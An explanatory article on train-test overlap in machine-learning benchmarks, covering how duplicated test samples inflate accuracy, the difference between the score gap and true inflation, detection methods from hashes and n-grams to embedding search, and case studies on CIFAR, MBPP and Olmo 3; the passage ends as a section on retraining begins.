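# Train-test overlap, inflated benchmark accuracy, and weighting test samples by difficulty

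## How overlap between training and test data raises a score

Train-test overlap occurs when a machine-learning model's training data contains samples identical or very similar to those in its test set. The model can get these test samples right by recall, so its score may overstate how well it will do on new data. Language-model researchers usually call this problem contamination. One proposed correction keeps the test set unchanged but gives more weight to the samples that least resemble the training data. The main example is the WOOD score (Weighting Out-of-Distribution). Whether such a correction can work depends on exactly how overlap affects a score.

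### What a test measures

The training set is the collection of examples a model learns from, such as photographs labeled with the name of the animal in each. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. The test set is another collection, which the developers keep out of training. They run the finished model on it and report the share of right answers as the model's accuracy.

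The test photographs already have labels, so the model's answers to them are useful only for estimating generalisation, meaning performance on cases outside the training set. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* define generalisation error as the average error over future cases from some distribution, that is, from a source that yields each kind of case with a certain frequency. Nobody can compute that average, so researchers estimate it from the test set. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, if the test samples come from the distribution of interest and had no part in training. The notes call the first condition "a big assumption, which is usually wrong", because the world changes. Overlap violates the second condition, because some of the test samples were also used in training.

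Accuracy on the training set can't substitute for test accuracy. Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that standard training typically brings a neural network to 95–100% accuracy on the training set, even when its test accuracy is far lower. The network even fits mislabelled examples, which it can only do by memorising them.

A textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *3.6. Generalization*, illustrates this with two students. Ellie memorises the answers to every past exam. Irene has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and gets 90% on any exam, old or new. If the examiner recycles old questions, Ellie scores 100%. If the questions are new, Irene still gets 90%, but Ellie may be unable to answer them. Real test sets with overlap usually mix recycled and new questions.

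### Kinds of overlap

Most overlap is accidental. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways it happens with language models. Developers collect training data from public websites that host test sets. Test authors often build their questions from material that was already public. And a company may store the questions that testers send to its model, then train the next model on them.

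The simplest case is an exact duplicate, where a test question such as "What is 17 × 24?" also appears in the training set with its answer. A near-duplicate differs in small ways, such as a copy of a photograph that is slightly cropped and has warmer colours. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, use the term only for two images from the same camera shot. Such small changes do little to stop the overlap from raising the score, because developers commonly train image models on shifted and recoloured variants of every training picture.

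A semantic duplicate of a test item shares its task or solution but not its wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, give an example from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. In the test exercise, the model must write a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. They found another function that does this, with different variable names and a different method, in the training data of the language model Olmo 3. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a more general problem with the same algorithm also counts.

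Finally, two distinct samples can come from the same source, like two photographs of one bird taken a minute apart. Feldman and Zhang looked for the training images that most helped a model classify a particular test image correctly, and the strongest pairs were near-duplicates or photographs taken together. Text samples can also share a source. SQuAD, a reading test, has questions based on Wikipedia articles, and a model may have trained on an article but not on the questions about it.

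That last example shows how blurred the boundary is. A model can answer a factual question only if the fact was somewhere in its training data. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, would count a verbatim copy of the question as contamination, but probably not a different sentence that states the fact.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A program can find exact duplicates by comparing characters or pixels. For the other kinds, it needs to measure how similar two samples are in content, usually by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a sample, so that samples with similar content tend to get similar lists. If each list is drawn as an arrow from a common origin, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of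 the two lists, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The training sample with the highest cosine similarity to a test sample is its nearest neighbour.

The network determines which samples count as close. Barz and Denzler trained theirs on the training images they wanted to search, including shifted and recoloured variants, so that its embeddings would largely ignore such changes. They still checked the closest pairs by eye, because a simple cut-off would have let in many false matches. Spiesberger and colleagues also found that high similarity did not guarantee a duplicate in text and code. Of the pairs they sampled with a cosine similarity above 0.8, 60–85% were real duplicates.

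### The arithmetic of a mixed test set

Suppose a share f of the test samples has duplicates in the training set. Write a(dup) for the model's accuracy on those samples and a(new) for its accuracy on the rest. With N test samples, the model gets f·N·a(dup) duplicated samples and (1 − f)·N·a(new) new ones right. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

accuracy = f·a(dup) + (1 − f)·a(new).

Subtract a(new) from both sides and the excess of the reported score over accuracy on new samples is

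gap = f·(a(dup) − a(new)).

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 200 of them have duplicates in the training data, so f = 0.2. If the model correctly answers 95% of the duplicated questions and 70% of the new ones, it gets 190 + 560 = 750 right and scores 75%. This is 5 points above its accuracy on new questions, which is f times the 25-point difference between the two accuracies (0.2 × 25 = 5).

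Since a(dup) cannot exceed 100%, the gap is never larger than f times the model's error rate on new samples. With a 10% overlap, a model that gets 90% of new samples right can gain at most 1 point, while one that gets 30% right can gain up to 7. This fits what Singh and colleagues saw in Llama 1, a family of language models from Meta. On some of the tests where the family scored highest, the larger models benefited less from overlap than the smaller ones, probably because they had less left to gain.

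### Why the gap is not the inflation

It is tempting to read those 5 points as the amount by which overlap raised the score. They may not be. The 200 duplicated questions could be easy ones that the model would mostly have got right anyway. Inflation proper compares the model with itself: its accuracy on the duplicated samples as trained, minus the accuracy it would have had on *the same samples* if the duplicates had been missing from training. Call the second figure a₀(dup). Then

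inflation = f·(a(dup) − a₀(dup)),

and the gap is the sum of this and a second term, f·(a₀(dup) − a(new)), which measures only how much easier the duplicated samples were to begin with. That term is negative if they were harder. In the example, four quite different situations produce the same 75%:

| Accuracy on the duplicated questions, had the duplicates been missing from training | Score without the overlap | Inflation (points) | Gap (points) |
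|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 0 | 5 |
| 85% | 73% | 2 | 5 |
| 70% | 70% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 66% | 9 | 5 |

The test results do not distinguish between these rows. The "estimated performance gain" of Singh and colleagues, a common statistic in this literature, measures the gap as the score on the whole test minus the score on its clean part. They say that it is correlational and warn that a poor detector of overlap may simply flag easy samples.

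The duplicated samples may be easier than the rest. *Excess Separability* (2026) argues that easy items are shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. Where duplicated samples are easier, the gap overstates the inflation. The gap can also understate it. The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), acknowledges that an unusually easy clean subset could hide the effect of memorisation. A gap near zero therefore doesn't show that overlap had no effect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) classifies 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, as overlapping with the training data and estimates virtually no effect on performance. The overlap may have had no effect,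 or the duplicated questions may have been harder and the duplicates in the training data raised the score enough to offset that.

Measuring inflation directly requires training the model twice, with and without the overlapping data. Feldman and Zhang define the effect of a single training example on a test sample as the probability that a model gets the sample right when the example is in the training set, minus the probability when it is not, over the randomness of training. Measuring this one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000, so they trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets and, for each example, compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found 1,462 test images (2.92% of the test set) on which at least one memorised training image had a substantial effect.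 For 1,298 of these, exactly one training image did.

In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison, between two language models trained in the same way except that one's training data also contained test questions, some of them many times over. The clean model's accuracy on those questions gives a₀(dup). They built simulated tests from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, in which 30% of the questions were duplicates from the training data. When the duplicates were questions that the clean model tended to get right, the raw score was off by only 0.5 points. When they were questions it tended to get wrong, the raw score was off by 29.2 points. A 30% overlap can add at most 30 points, so training on the duplicates had turned nearly every wrong answer to them into a right one. These questions had appeared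 64 or 256 times in training. With a single copy of each and no selection by difficulty, the error was 1.8 points.

Some designs try to hold difficulty fixed without a second training run. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares how well a model does on each question's original wording and on a paraphrase. The assumption is that a model with the skill should do equally well on both. This can expose memorised wording, but it would probably miss gains from semantic duplicates, because those should help with both versions.

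The formula assumes that duplicates leave accuracy on the other test samples unchanged, but they may not. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on exact duplicates of half of MuSR, a set of murder-mystery puzzles. Accuracy rose from 66% to 87.9% on that half, and to 87.3% on the half without duplicates. The score on the whole test rose by more than 21 points, yet it was only 0.3 points higher than the score on the half without duplicates. Some of the rise may come from the worked solutions, written by a stronger model, that accompanied the puzzles. Still, where duplicates also raise accuracy on a test's remaining samples, comparing duplicated and new samples will not show that increase.

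### Three remedies and what they need

The first remedy is to remove the overlap. Removing it from the training data and retraining the model comes closest to measuring inflation as defined, but this requires the data, a detector that catches the relevant kinds of duplicate, and the money for another training run. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that a drop in score after retraining may reflect the loss of ordinary practice material as well as of memorised items. Removing the overlapping samples from the test instead costs far less, but it still requires knowledge of the training data, which outsiders often lack. Zhang and colleagues examined 30 leading language models in 2024 and found that only 9 had open training data or adequate overlap statistics.

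Replacing the overlapping test samples keeps the test the same size, but the replacements must match the originals in kind and difficulty. Barz and Denzler found duplicates for 3.3% of the test images in the image dataset CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100. They drew replacements from the larger collection behind both datasets and compared each candidate by eye with its three nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-100 they also had to infer the labelling rules, which its makers never published. For language models, the usual replacement is a question written after the model's training cutoff, which stays new only until a later model trains on more recent data.

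Reweighting keeps every test sample but counts some less than others. Each sample's weight is calculated from either its similarity to the training data or the estimated chance that the model memorised it. Dropping a sample is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. Wei and colleagues weight each question by the probability that the model did not memorise it. To calibrate those probabilities, a developer plants a few test questions in the training data, and about ten were enough.

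Down-weighting the duplicated samples moves a score towards a(new), not towards the score the model would have had without the overlap. In the table above, it gives 70% in every row, although the correct score ranges from 66% to 75%. In the simulated MMLU tests, down-weighting reduced the error only from 29.2 to 22.3 points when the duplicated questions were hard, and raised it from 0.5 to 7.5 when they were easy. A better correction requires estimating how the model would have answered the duplicated questions, which means estimating how difficult they are. Wei and colleagues tried this by replacing the observed answers with predictions based on a second language model. This cut the error from 29.2 to 10.5 points when the duplicated questions were hard, but raised it from 0.5 to 15.5 when they were easy.

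## Finding the test samples that resemble training data

Researchers have to find the overlapping test samples before they can remove, replace or reweight them. There are too many pairs to compare by eye. Even CIFAR-10, a small dataset, has 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images, which make 500 million pairs. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, they had about 350 million texts to compare with each test item.

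Searches for overlap go in stages, starting with the comparison that needs the least compute. Hashing finds exact copies, and matching runs of words or characters finds copied passages. Nearest-neighbour search in an embedding space finds looser resemblances, and a person or a language model then judges which of these candidates are real duplicates.

### Exact hashes

A hash function turns a text or file of any length into a short code. Identical inputs always get the same code and different inputs almost never do, so a program can hash each training sample once and then check whether each test sample's code is among the results. This method needs no similarity threshold. The only choice is how much to standardise the samples beforehand, for instance by ignoring capitals and repeated spaces. Otherwise a single extra space produces a new code, as does saving a photograph again at slightly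 lower quality.

Exact matching finds little in data that has already been cleaned of exact duplicates. Barz and Denzler found no exact duplicates in CIFAR-10, yet hundreds of its test images had altered copies or close lookalikes in the training set. The check is still worth running because it takes almost no compute and mistakes happen. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of 1,000 logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. The Olmo team had reported that model's ZebraLogic score and has since corrected the error.

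### Shared runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. A filter splits each test question into its overlapping n-grams and flags any training document that contains one of them, or more than a set share. This catches a question pasted into the middle of a long web page, which a hash of the whole page would miss.

The main threshold is n, the length of the run. If n is too small, stock phrases such as "write a function that returns" cause false matches, and if it is too large, light editing can hide a copy. For example, every run of 13 words in a 25-word question includes the 13th word, so replacing that word leaves nothing for a filter with n = 13 to match. Questions with fewer than n words have no run to match even when they are copied exactly. The MBPP exercise "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure" is ten words long, so it contains no 13-gram, although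 its solution code may contain some.

Developers use n-grams of different lengths. In the nine model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, n ranged from 10 (DeepSeek-R1) to 20 (Claude Opus 4.5), and 13 was the most common. For GPT-4, OpenAI instead searched for matching strings of 50 characters.

Another option is Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. If each text has 100 distinct n-grams and they share 90, the similarity is 90/110, or about 0.82. MinHash estimates this from short fingerprints of the texts, which is fast enough for large collections. A cut-off of, for example, 0.8 catches whole documents that differ in a few places, but it misses a question inside a much longer page because the rest of the page makes the denominator much larger.

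All of these methods compare wording, so they usually miss paraphrases, translations, and programs with the same purpose but different code.

### Nearest neighbours: the CIFAR search

Altered images have to be compared by content. Barz and Denzler describe their search of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in enough detail to serve as a worked example. Each dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each only 32 by 32 pixels.

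1. They trained a small image classifier on the training images and took the numbers from one of its last layers as each image's embedding. They scaled every embedding to length 1.
2. For each test image, they found the single nearest training image.
3. They sorted the resulting pairs by distance, closest first.
4. One annotator went down the list and put each pair into one of four classes. In an *exact duplicate*, almost all pixels match. A *near-duplicate* is the same shot, processed differently. A *very similar* pair has different content, but the difference shows only at second glance. Every other pair is *different*.
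5. The annotator stopped after labelling 20 pairs in a row as different.

Scaling the embeddings to length 1 makes sorting by distance equivalent to sorting by cosine similarity. The squared distance between two such embeddings equals 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity), so the distance shrinks as the cosine similarity grows.

The annotator found 286 CIFAR-10 test images with a duplicate in the training set, and 891 in CIFAR-100. The 3.3% and 10% given earlier also include 39 and 104 duplicates within the test sets. Without those, the train-test overlap is 2.9% and 8.9%. Most of the duplicates were near-duplicates. The duplicates were spread unevenly across classes. In CIFAR-100, the cockroach class had 33, while the bowl, bus and forest classes had none. Barz and Denzler suspect that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates because its classes are narrower. They suggest it is easier to find 5,000 different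 pictures of birds than 500 of maple trees.

The stopping rule saves a lot of work, but it can end the search before finding every duplicate. If 5% of the pairs at some distance are still duplicates, the chance that a run of 20 such pairs contains none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The rule is safe only if duplicates become very rare beyond a certain distance, and that depends on how well the embedding separates copies from lookalikes.

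### Why another search found 8%

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for CIFAR-10. While removing near-duplicates from it, they noticed many in the original test set and counted about 800, or 8% of the test images. Their count covers only matches between test and training images, so it should be compared with the figure of 286, and it is nearly three times as large.

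Barz and Denzler mention the discrepancy without explaining it, but differences between the two procedures may explain it. Barz and Denzler considered one candidate per test image. Recht and colleagues inspected up to 20, taking the ten nearest training images by pixel distance and the ten nearest by SSIM, a measure that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. They also don't mention stopping early. Their search could therefore catch a duplicate that came second in Barz and Denzler's ranking, or one so far down the sorted list that Barz and Denzler's annotator never reached it.

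The definitions of a near-duplicate also differ, though it is less clear which is looser. Recht and colleagues counted two images as near-duplicates if they showed the same object in the same pose, allowing for small shifts and changes in zoom, colour and stretch, but not for rotation. As written, this is no looser than Barz and Denzler's scheme, which accepts "very similar" pairs with different content, but two people may well judge images this small differently. The wider search probably explains most of the gap, but only a pair-by-pair comparison of the two lists could confirm this. A count of duplicates means little without the definition, the number of candidates per test sample and the rule for stopping.

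### Cut-offs for image copies

When researchers have millions of images, they often skip the manual sorting and accept every pair above a chosen similarity cut-off. A popular tool is SSCD, a network trained to recognise altered copies of an image. Two recent projects used it with different cut-offs.

Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), in *FineVision*, assembled about 17 million images for training models that handle both pictures and text, and compared them with the images in 66 benchmarks. They flagged images using a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.95, chosen to keep false positives down. This flagged 1.02% of their images (more than 170,000), compared with 2.15–3.05% in three comparable datasets. These percentages are shares of the training images, so they don't measure how much of any one benchmark is affected. They did not regard a flag as proof of contamination and released the collection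 with the flagged images still in it.

Tran, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *ViCLIP-OT*, used a cut-off of 0.8. They had trained a model to match images with Vietnamese captions and wanted to test it on two datasets it had not trained on. In KTVIC, which shows scenes from daily life in Vietnam, 401 of the 558 test images (72%) had a match in the model's training data. In Crossmodal-3600, which has photographs from around the world, none of the 3,600 images had one. A cut-off of 0.8 evidently doesn't flag photographs at random, but some of the 401 may be different pictures of similar scenes. Removing all 401 left only 157 test images, so Tran and colleagues also tested on what remained of KTVIC's training portion.

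The two choices make sense because a false match in FineVision could lead someone to discard a useful training image, whereas a missed match in KTVIC would leave the test set contaminated. When the result depends heavily on the cut-off, it helps to report the number of matches at several cut-offs.

### Eleven language tasks

A cut-off also depends on the network that produces the embeddings. In *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023) searched eleven English text classification and question answering datasets. They embedded every sample twice, once with a general-purpose sentence network and once with a network they had first trained on the task.

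The two networks often gave different nearest neighbours. One test question is about who heads the executive department of West Virginia's government. Its nearest neighbour in the general embedding is about who heads the executive branch of the government. Its nearest neighbour in the task-specific embedding is about who began the Reformed movement in Zurich, perhaps because that answer is also a person. Neither neighbour is a duplicate, since their answers differ from the test question's.

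Kambhatla and colleagues also gave each test sample a similarity score, the average cosine similarity to its five nearest training samples:

similarity score = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5.

On WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences that test common sense, the average score was 0.59 with the general embedding and 0.88 with the task-specific one. A cut-off of 0.8 would therefore be much stricter with the general embedding. The score also rises with the size of the training set, because more samples give more chances of a close match. On Natural Questions, with the general embedding, the score averaged 0.48 against 1,000 random training samples and 0.72 against all of them.

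To measure how well the neighbours predict the labels, they gave each test sample the label of its nearest training sample. With the general embedding, this got 90% right on AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics, compared with 26% for random guessing and 95% for a trained model. On WinoGrande, it got 52%, hardly better than a coin toss. High accuracy does not prove that there are duplicates, because two different articles can share a label, such as reports on separate football matches that are both labelled "sports".

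The task-specific embedding gives even less reliable evidence of overlap. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, copying the label of the nearest training sample was right 89% of the time with the task-specific embedding, almost as often as the trained model, compared with 46% with the general one. Training places samples with the same label close together, so copying labels largely reproduces the model's predictions.

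Overall, the datasets of naturally occurring text had more overlap than those people had written or generated for the purpose. The naturally occurring datasets were also easier, and Kambhatla and colleagues note that their study cannot separate the two effects.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Semantic duplicates are the hardest to find, because two texts with similar embeddings may share only a topic. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 GB of text in total. This took about two days on eight high-end GPUs. For each MBPP exercise and CodeForces problem, they kept the 0.1% of texts with the highest cosine similarity. They took 100 of these from each of five training datasets and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each was a duplicate. The larger Gemini 3 Pro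 then rechecked the pairs Flash had flagged.

The share of real duplicates rose steeply with similarity. It was below 1% for cosine similarities under about 0.35, climbed fastest between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached the 60–85% already mentioned for pairs above 0.8. From this curve, the researchers suggest a practical cut-off between 0.5 and 0.6. Their method, which is a good way to set a threshold for any embedding, is to judge a sample of pairs at each level of similarity and choose the level at which false matches and missed duplicates are both tolerable.

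The judge also makes mistakes, which Spiesberger and colleagues measured by labelling 190 pairs by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent, but when the test problem was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

By this procedure, 76% of the CodeForces problems and 100% of the MBPP exercises had at least one semantic duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and they searched only part of the corpus. But false positives inflate the figures, since a single false match is enough to count an item as duplicated. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of pairs, an item with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would still have a 63% chance of a false match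 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The recheck by Gemini 3 Pro should have removed many of these errors. The MBPP figure is still credible without it, because about 90% of the exercises had a duplicate even when only the top match counted. The CodeForces figure is less certain, because it was 28% with only the top match and reached 76% only with the top 100.

The MBPP result is also partly due to how basic the exercises are. One is to calculate the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short function that does this in another programming language. Another is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is the textbook problem of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, which the same algorithm solves. Any large collection of code will contain examples like these, and it is debatable whether a model that learned from them has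 seen the test or simply learned to program.

Spiesberger and colleagues also estimate how common duplicates are. About 40% of the MBPP matches in the top 0.1% were real duplicates, which gives 4 duplicates of any given exercise per 10,000 training texts. This looks too high for the corpus as a whole. The MBPP test set they used has 257 exercises, so at that rate duplicates would make up about a tenth of all training texts, unless many texts each matched several exercises.

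### How little the standard filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran developers' published filters and some standard alternatives on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The table gives the share of pairs each filter removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: matching strings of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
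| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more) with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Detector for copied code | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings (cosine similarity of 0.8 or more) | not run | 0.20% |
| All of these together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. On MBPP, the embedding filter removed 0.20%, less than matching 50-character strings did. An embedding filter can therefore miss some kinds of duplicate if its similarity cut-off is too high.

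The Olmo team had already filtered the corpus before the search, so the copies that were easiest to detect were probably gone. The rates in the table therefore measure what share of the remaining duplicates another round of filtering would remove, not what share of *all* duplicates the filters would catch in raw data.

Most of those remaining pairs had little wording in common. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problems had different statements but the same algorithm. Another 23% of the MBPP pairs matched an exercise with a more general version of it, and 8% matched an exercise with a solution in a different programming language. But about 15% of the CodeForces pairs were nearly word-for-word copies, more than all the filters together removed.

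Spiesberger and colleagues recommend filtering with a small model that recognises semantic duplicates, and trained two as a first attempt. On a validation set of MBPP pairs, 97.7% of the pairs the model flagged were duplicates, and it found 89% of all the duplicates. But a quarter of the validation pairs were duplicates. In a raw corpus, almost every text is unrelated to the test, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce more false matches than real ones. Such a model could replace the expensive judge, but it would still need a nearest-neighbour search to find candidates.

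### When the training data are secret

All of these methods need the training data. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 30 models in 2024, and nine met their disclosure standard. Four of the nine (Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2) had open training data, so anyone could search it. The developers of the other five (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Palmyra X V3 and Apple Intelligence) had published an analysis of the overlap or an account of how they filtered it out. Of the 21 models that fell short, Gemini 1.5 Pro had an analysis with too little detail about the method, and the other 20, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, had no analysis. Zhang and colleagues obtained new information about three more models by contacting the developers.

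To meet the standard, a developer with closed data only had to report the overlap for its public benchmarks and describe its method clearly. Zhang and colleagues did not assess whether the method was good, so a 13-gram analysis would pass even though it misses nearly all of the semantic duplicates in the table above.

Outsiders can look for signs of overlap in a model's behaviour. One test is to give the model the name of a benchmark and the beginning of a sample, and check whether it can complete the sample. Another looks at the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a sample, since a text that was not in its training data is likely to contain a few words with very low probabilities. A third uses the order of the questions, which a model trained on the benchmark file may have memorised. Zhang and colleagues point out that some of these tests work only if the sample occurred often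 enough in training, and that a developer could train a model not to reveal what it has memorised. Spiesberger and colleagues note that the tests are also unlikely to detect semantic duplicates, because they generally depend on exact wording.

Some benchmark authors add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can use to filter the benchmark out of their training data. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on files from the benchmark. But a copy of the questions without the string will pass the filter, and many benchmarks have no canary.

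More recent model reports are little better. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed reports up to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and found that every filter the developers name compares strings. Google mentions a semantic method in its Gemini 2.5 report but does not specify it. According to the survey, reports on later releases either omit the subject or refer back to older reports. For these models, an outsider cannot calculate how close a test sample is to the training data, so any weighting by similarity has to use another collection of text as a stand-in.

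## Measuring how much the overlap inflates the score

A search for duplicates gives the share f of duplicated test samples, but not the accuracy the model would have had on them without the duplicates. Researchers estimate the inflation in four ways, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. compare the model's score on the duplicated test samples with its score on the rest;
2. replace the duplicated samples with new ones and test again;
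3. retrain the model without the duplicates;
4. retrain it with controls for the other effects of removing data.

### Comparing duplicated samples with the rest

The first method needs only a trained model and a list of duplicates. *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media* applies it to eardrum photographs from Chile. Of the 160 test images, 84 (52%) had a near-duplicate in the training set, and models of four designs scored significantly higher on these than on the other 76. This gap is consistent with memorisation, but the 84 images may also have been easier to classify.

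A model can even score lower on test samples that overlap with its training set than on the rest. *From benchmark to user* examines a program that marks signs of disease in photographs of the mouth. Its training set contained near-duplicates of 259 of the 1,500 test images, yet its detection score (from 0 to 1) was 0.660 on those images and 0.772 on the others. The duplicated images may have been harder, since they contained an average of 8.8 labelled objects each, compared with 6.0 in the others. The duplication itself probably did not lower the score.

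Developers still use this method. The report on the small language model *IronLLM* (2026) concludes that contamination had limited impact, because removing the overlapping samples changed most benchmark scores by less than 2.5 points and slightly raised several. As with Llama 3, the scores could still be inflated despite this small change if the removed samples were harder than the rest.

CIFAR-100 is a more convincing case because the difference is so large. Barz and Denzler tested ResNet-110, an image classifier with 110 layers, and it got 26.05% of the 10,000 test images wrong. On the 891 images with a duplicate in the training set, its error rate was only 2.9%. That is 26 of its 2,605 errors, which leaves 2,579 errors on the other 9,109 images:

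error on the rest = (0.2605 − 0.0891 × 0.029) / 0.9109 = 28.3%.

The gap is therefore about 2.3 points. It equals the inflation only if the 891 images would have been as hard as the rest without duplicates in the training set. They came disproportionately from certain classes, such as oranges and keyboards, while bowls had no duplicates. If oranges are easier to recognise than bowls, some of the gap comes from easier images. Because the error rate is ten times lower on the duplicates, memorisation probably explains most of the gap, but this comparison doesn't show how much.

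### Replacing the duplicates

Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicated images and called the new test sets ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. The training sets stayed the same, so they could run each trained model on both versions. These are the error rates:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91% | 6.43% | 27.82% | 31.34% |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 26.05% | 29.24% |
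| Wide ResNet | 3.89% | 4.25% | 18.95% | 21.48% |
| DenseNet | 3.90% | 4.20% | 18.62% | 21.02% |
| ResNeXt | 3.56% | 3.95% | 18.38% | 20.84% |
| PyramidNet | 3.58% | 4.00% | 17.05% | 19.38% |

On average, the error rate rose by 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100.

For ResNet-110, the error on ciFAIR-100 is 29.24%, almost a point higher than the 28.3% calculated for the images without duplicates. The two figures would have been about equal if the replacements had been as hard as those images, so the replacements must have been harder. ResNet-110 made 2,924 errors on ciFAIR-100. At most 2,579 of them can be on images kept from the old test set, so at least 345 are on the replacements. Barz and Denzler replaced about 995 images (the 891, plus 104 duplicates within the test set), so the error rate on the replacements is 35% or more, which is too far above 28.3% for chance to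 be a plausible explanation.

There are several possible reasons. Barz and Denzler had to infer the labelling rules, and they accepted some drawings, cartoons and pictures with several objects. The makers of CIFAR-100 had already chosen images from the source collection, and those left over may be less clear. The search also probably missed some duplicates, which would make the 9,109 remaining images look easier than they should.

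The inflation is therefore 2.3 points if the 891 originals would have been as hard as the rest of the old test set, and at least 2.8 points if they would have been as hard as their replacements.

On CIFAR-10, harder replacements account for most of the increase in error rate. ResNet-110 made no errors on the 286 duplicated images, and leaving them out raises its error rate only from 5.26% to 5.41%, compared with 5.77% on ciFAIR-10. By the same reasoning as before, the model got at least 51 of the 325 replacements wrong, or 16%, about three times its error rate on the images that ciFAIR-10 kept.

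A larger count of duplicates doesn't change the picture much. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, used their own figure of 8% to calculate how much duplicates could matter on CIFAR-10. They took a model with 93% accuracy and assumed that it got every duplicated image right, which is realistic because most classifiers got 99–100% of them right. Then

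0.93 = 0.92 × a(new) + 0.08 × 1.00,

so a(new) is 0.924 and the gap is about 0.6 points. On the new test set that Recht and colleagues had built from scratch, models of this kind lost 8 to 9 points.

Strictly, the 0.6 points are a limit on the gap, not on the inflation, which would be larger if the duplicated images were unusually hard. But the inflation could reach 8 points only if the model would have got all of these images wrong without the duplicates. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images in the new set, even though they had copied the original selection procedure as closely as they could, down to the search keywords. A drop on a new test set is therefore poor evidence of inflation unless the researchers can show that the two sets are equally difficult.

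With text, researchers can get closer to equal difficulty by rewording the original question. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* tests how much contamination this method can detect, using 74 language models, each trained further on one benchmark under known conditions. Some were trained on the original test questions, some on reworded ones, and others only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions. A sound method should find no contamination in this last group.

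Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models on text that included up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. With about 100 copies, scores rose to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to those of uncontaminated models, which were practically zero, so rewording exposed all of the inflation. But these models had at most 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and could hardly do mathematics. A more capable model might learn a method from the duplicates and keep part of its gain on reworded problems.

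### Retraining without the duplicates

Retraining avoids the problem of matching difficulty because the test samples stay the same. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* to audit learned metrics, which are models trained to predict the score people would give an image caption. Researchers use these metrics to compare captioning systems.

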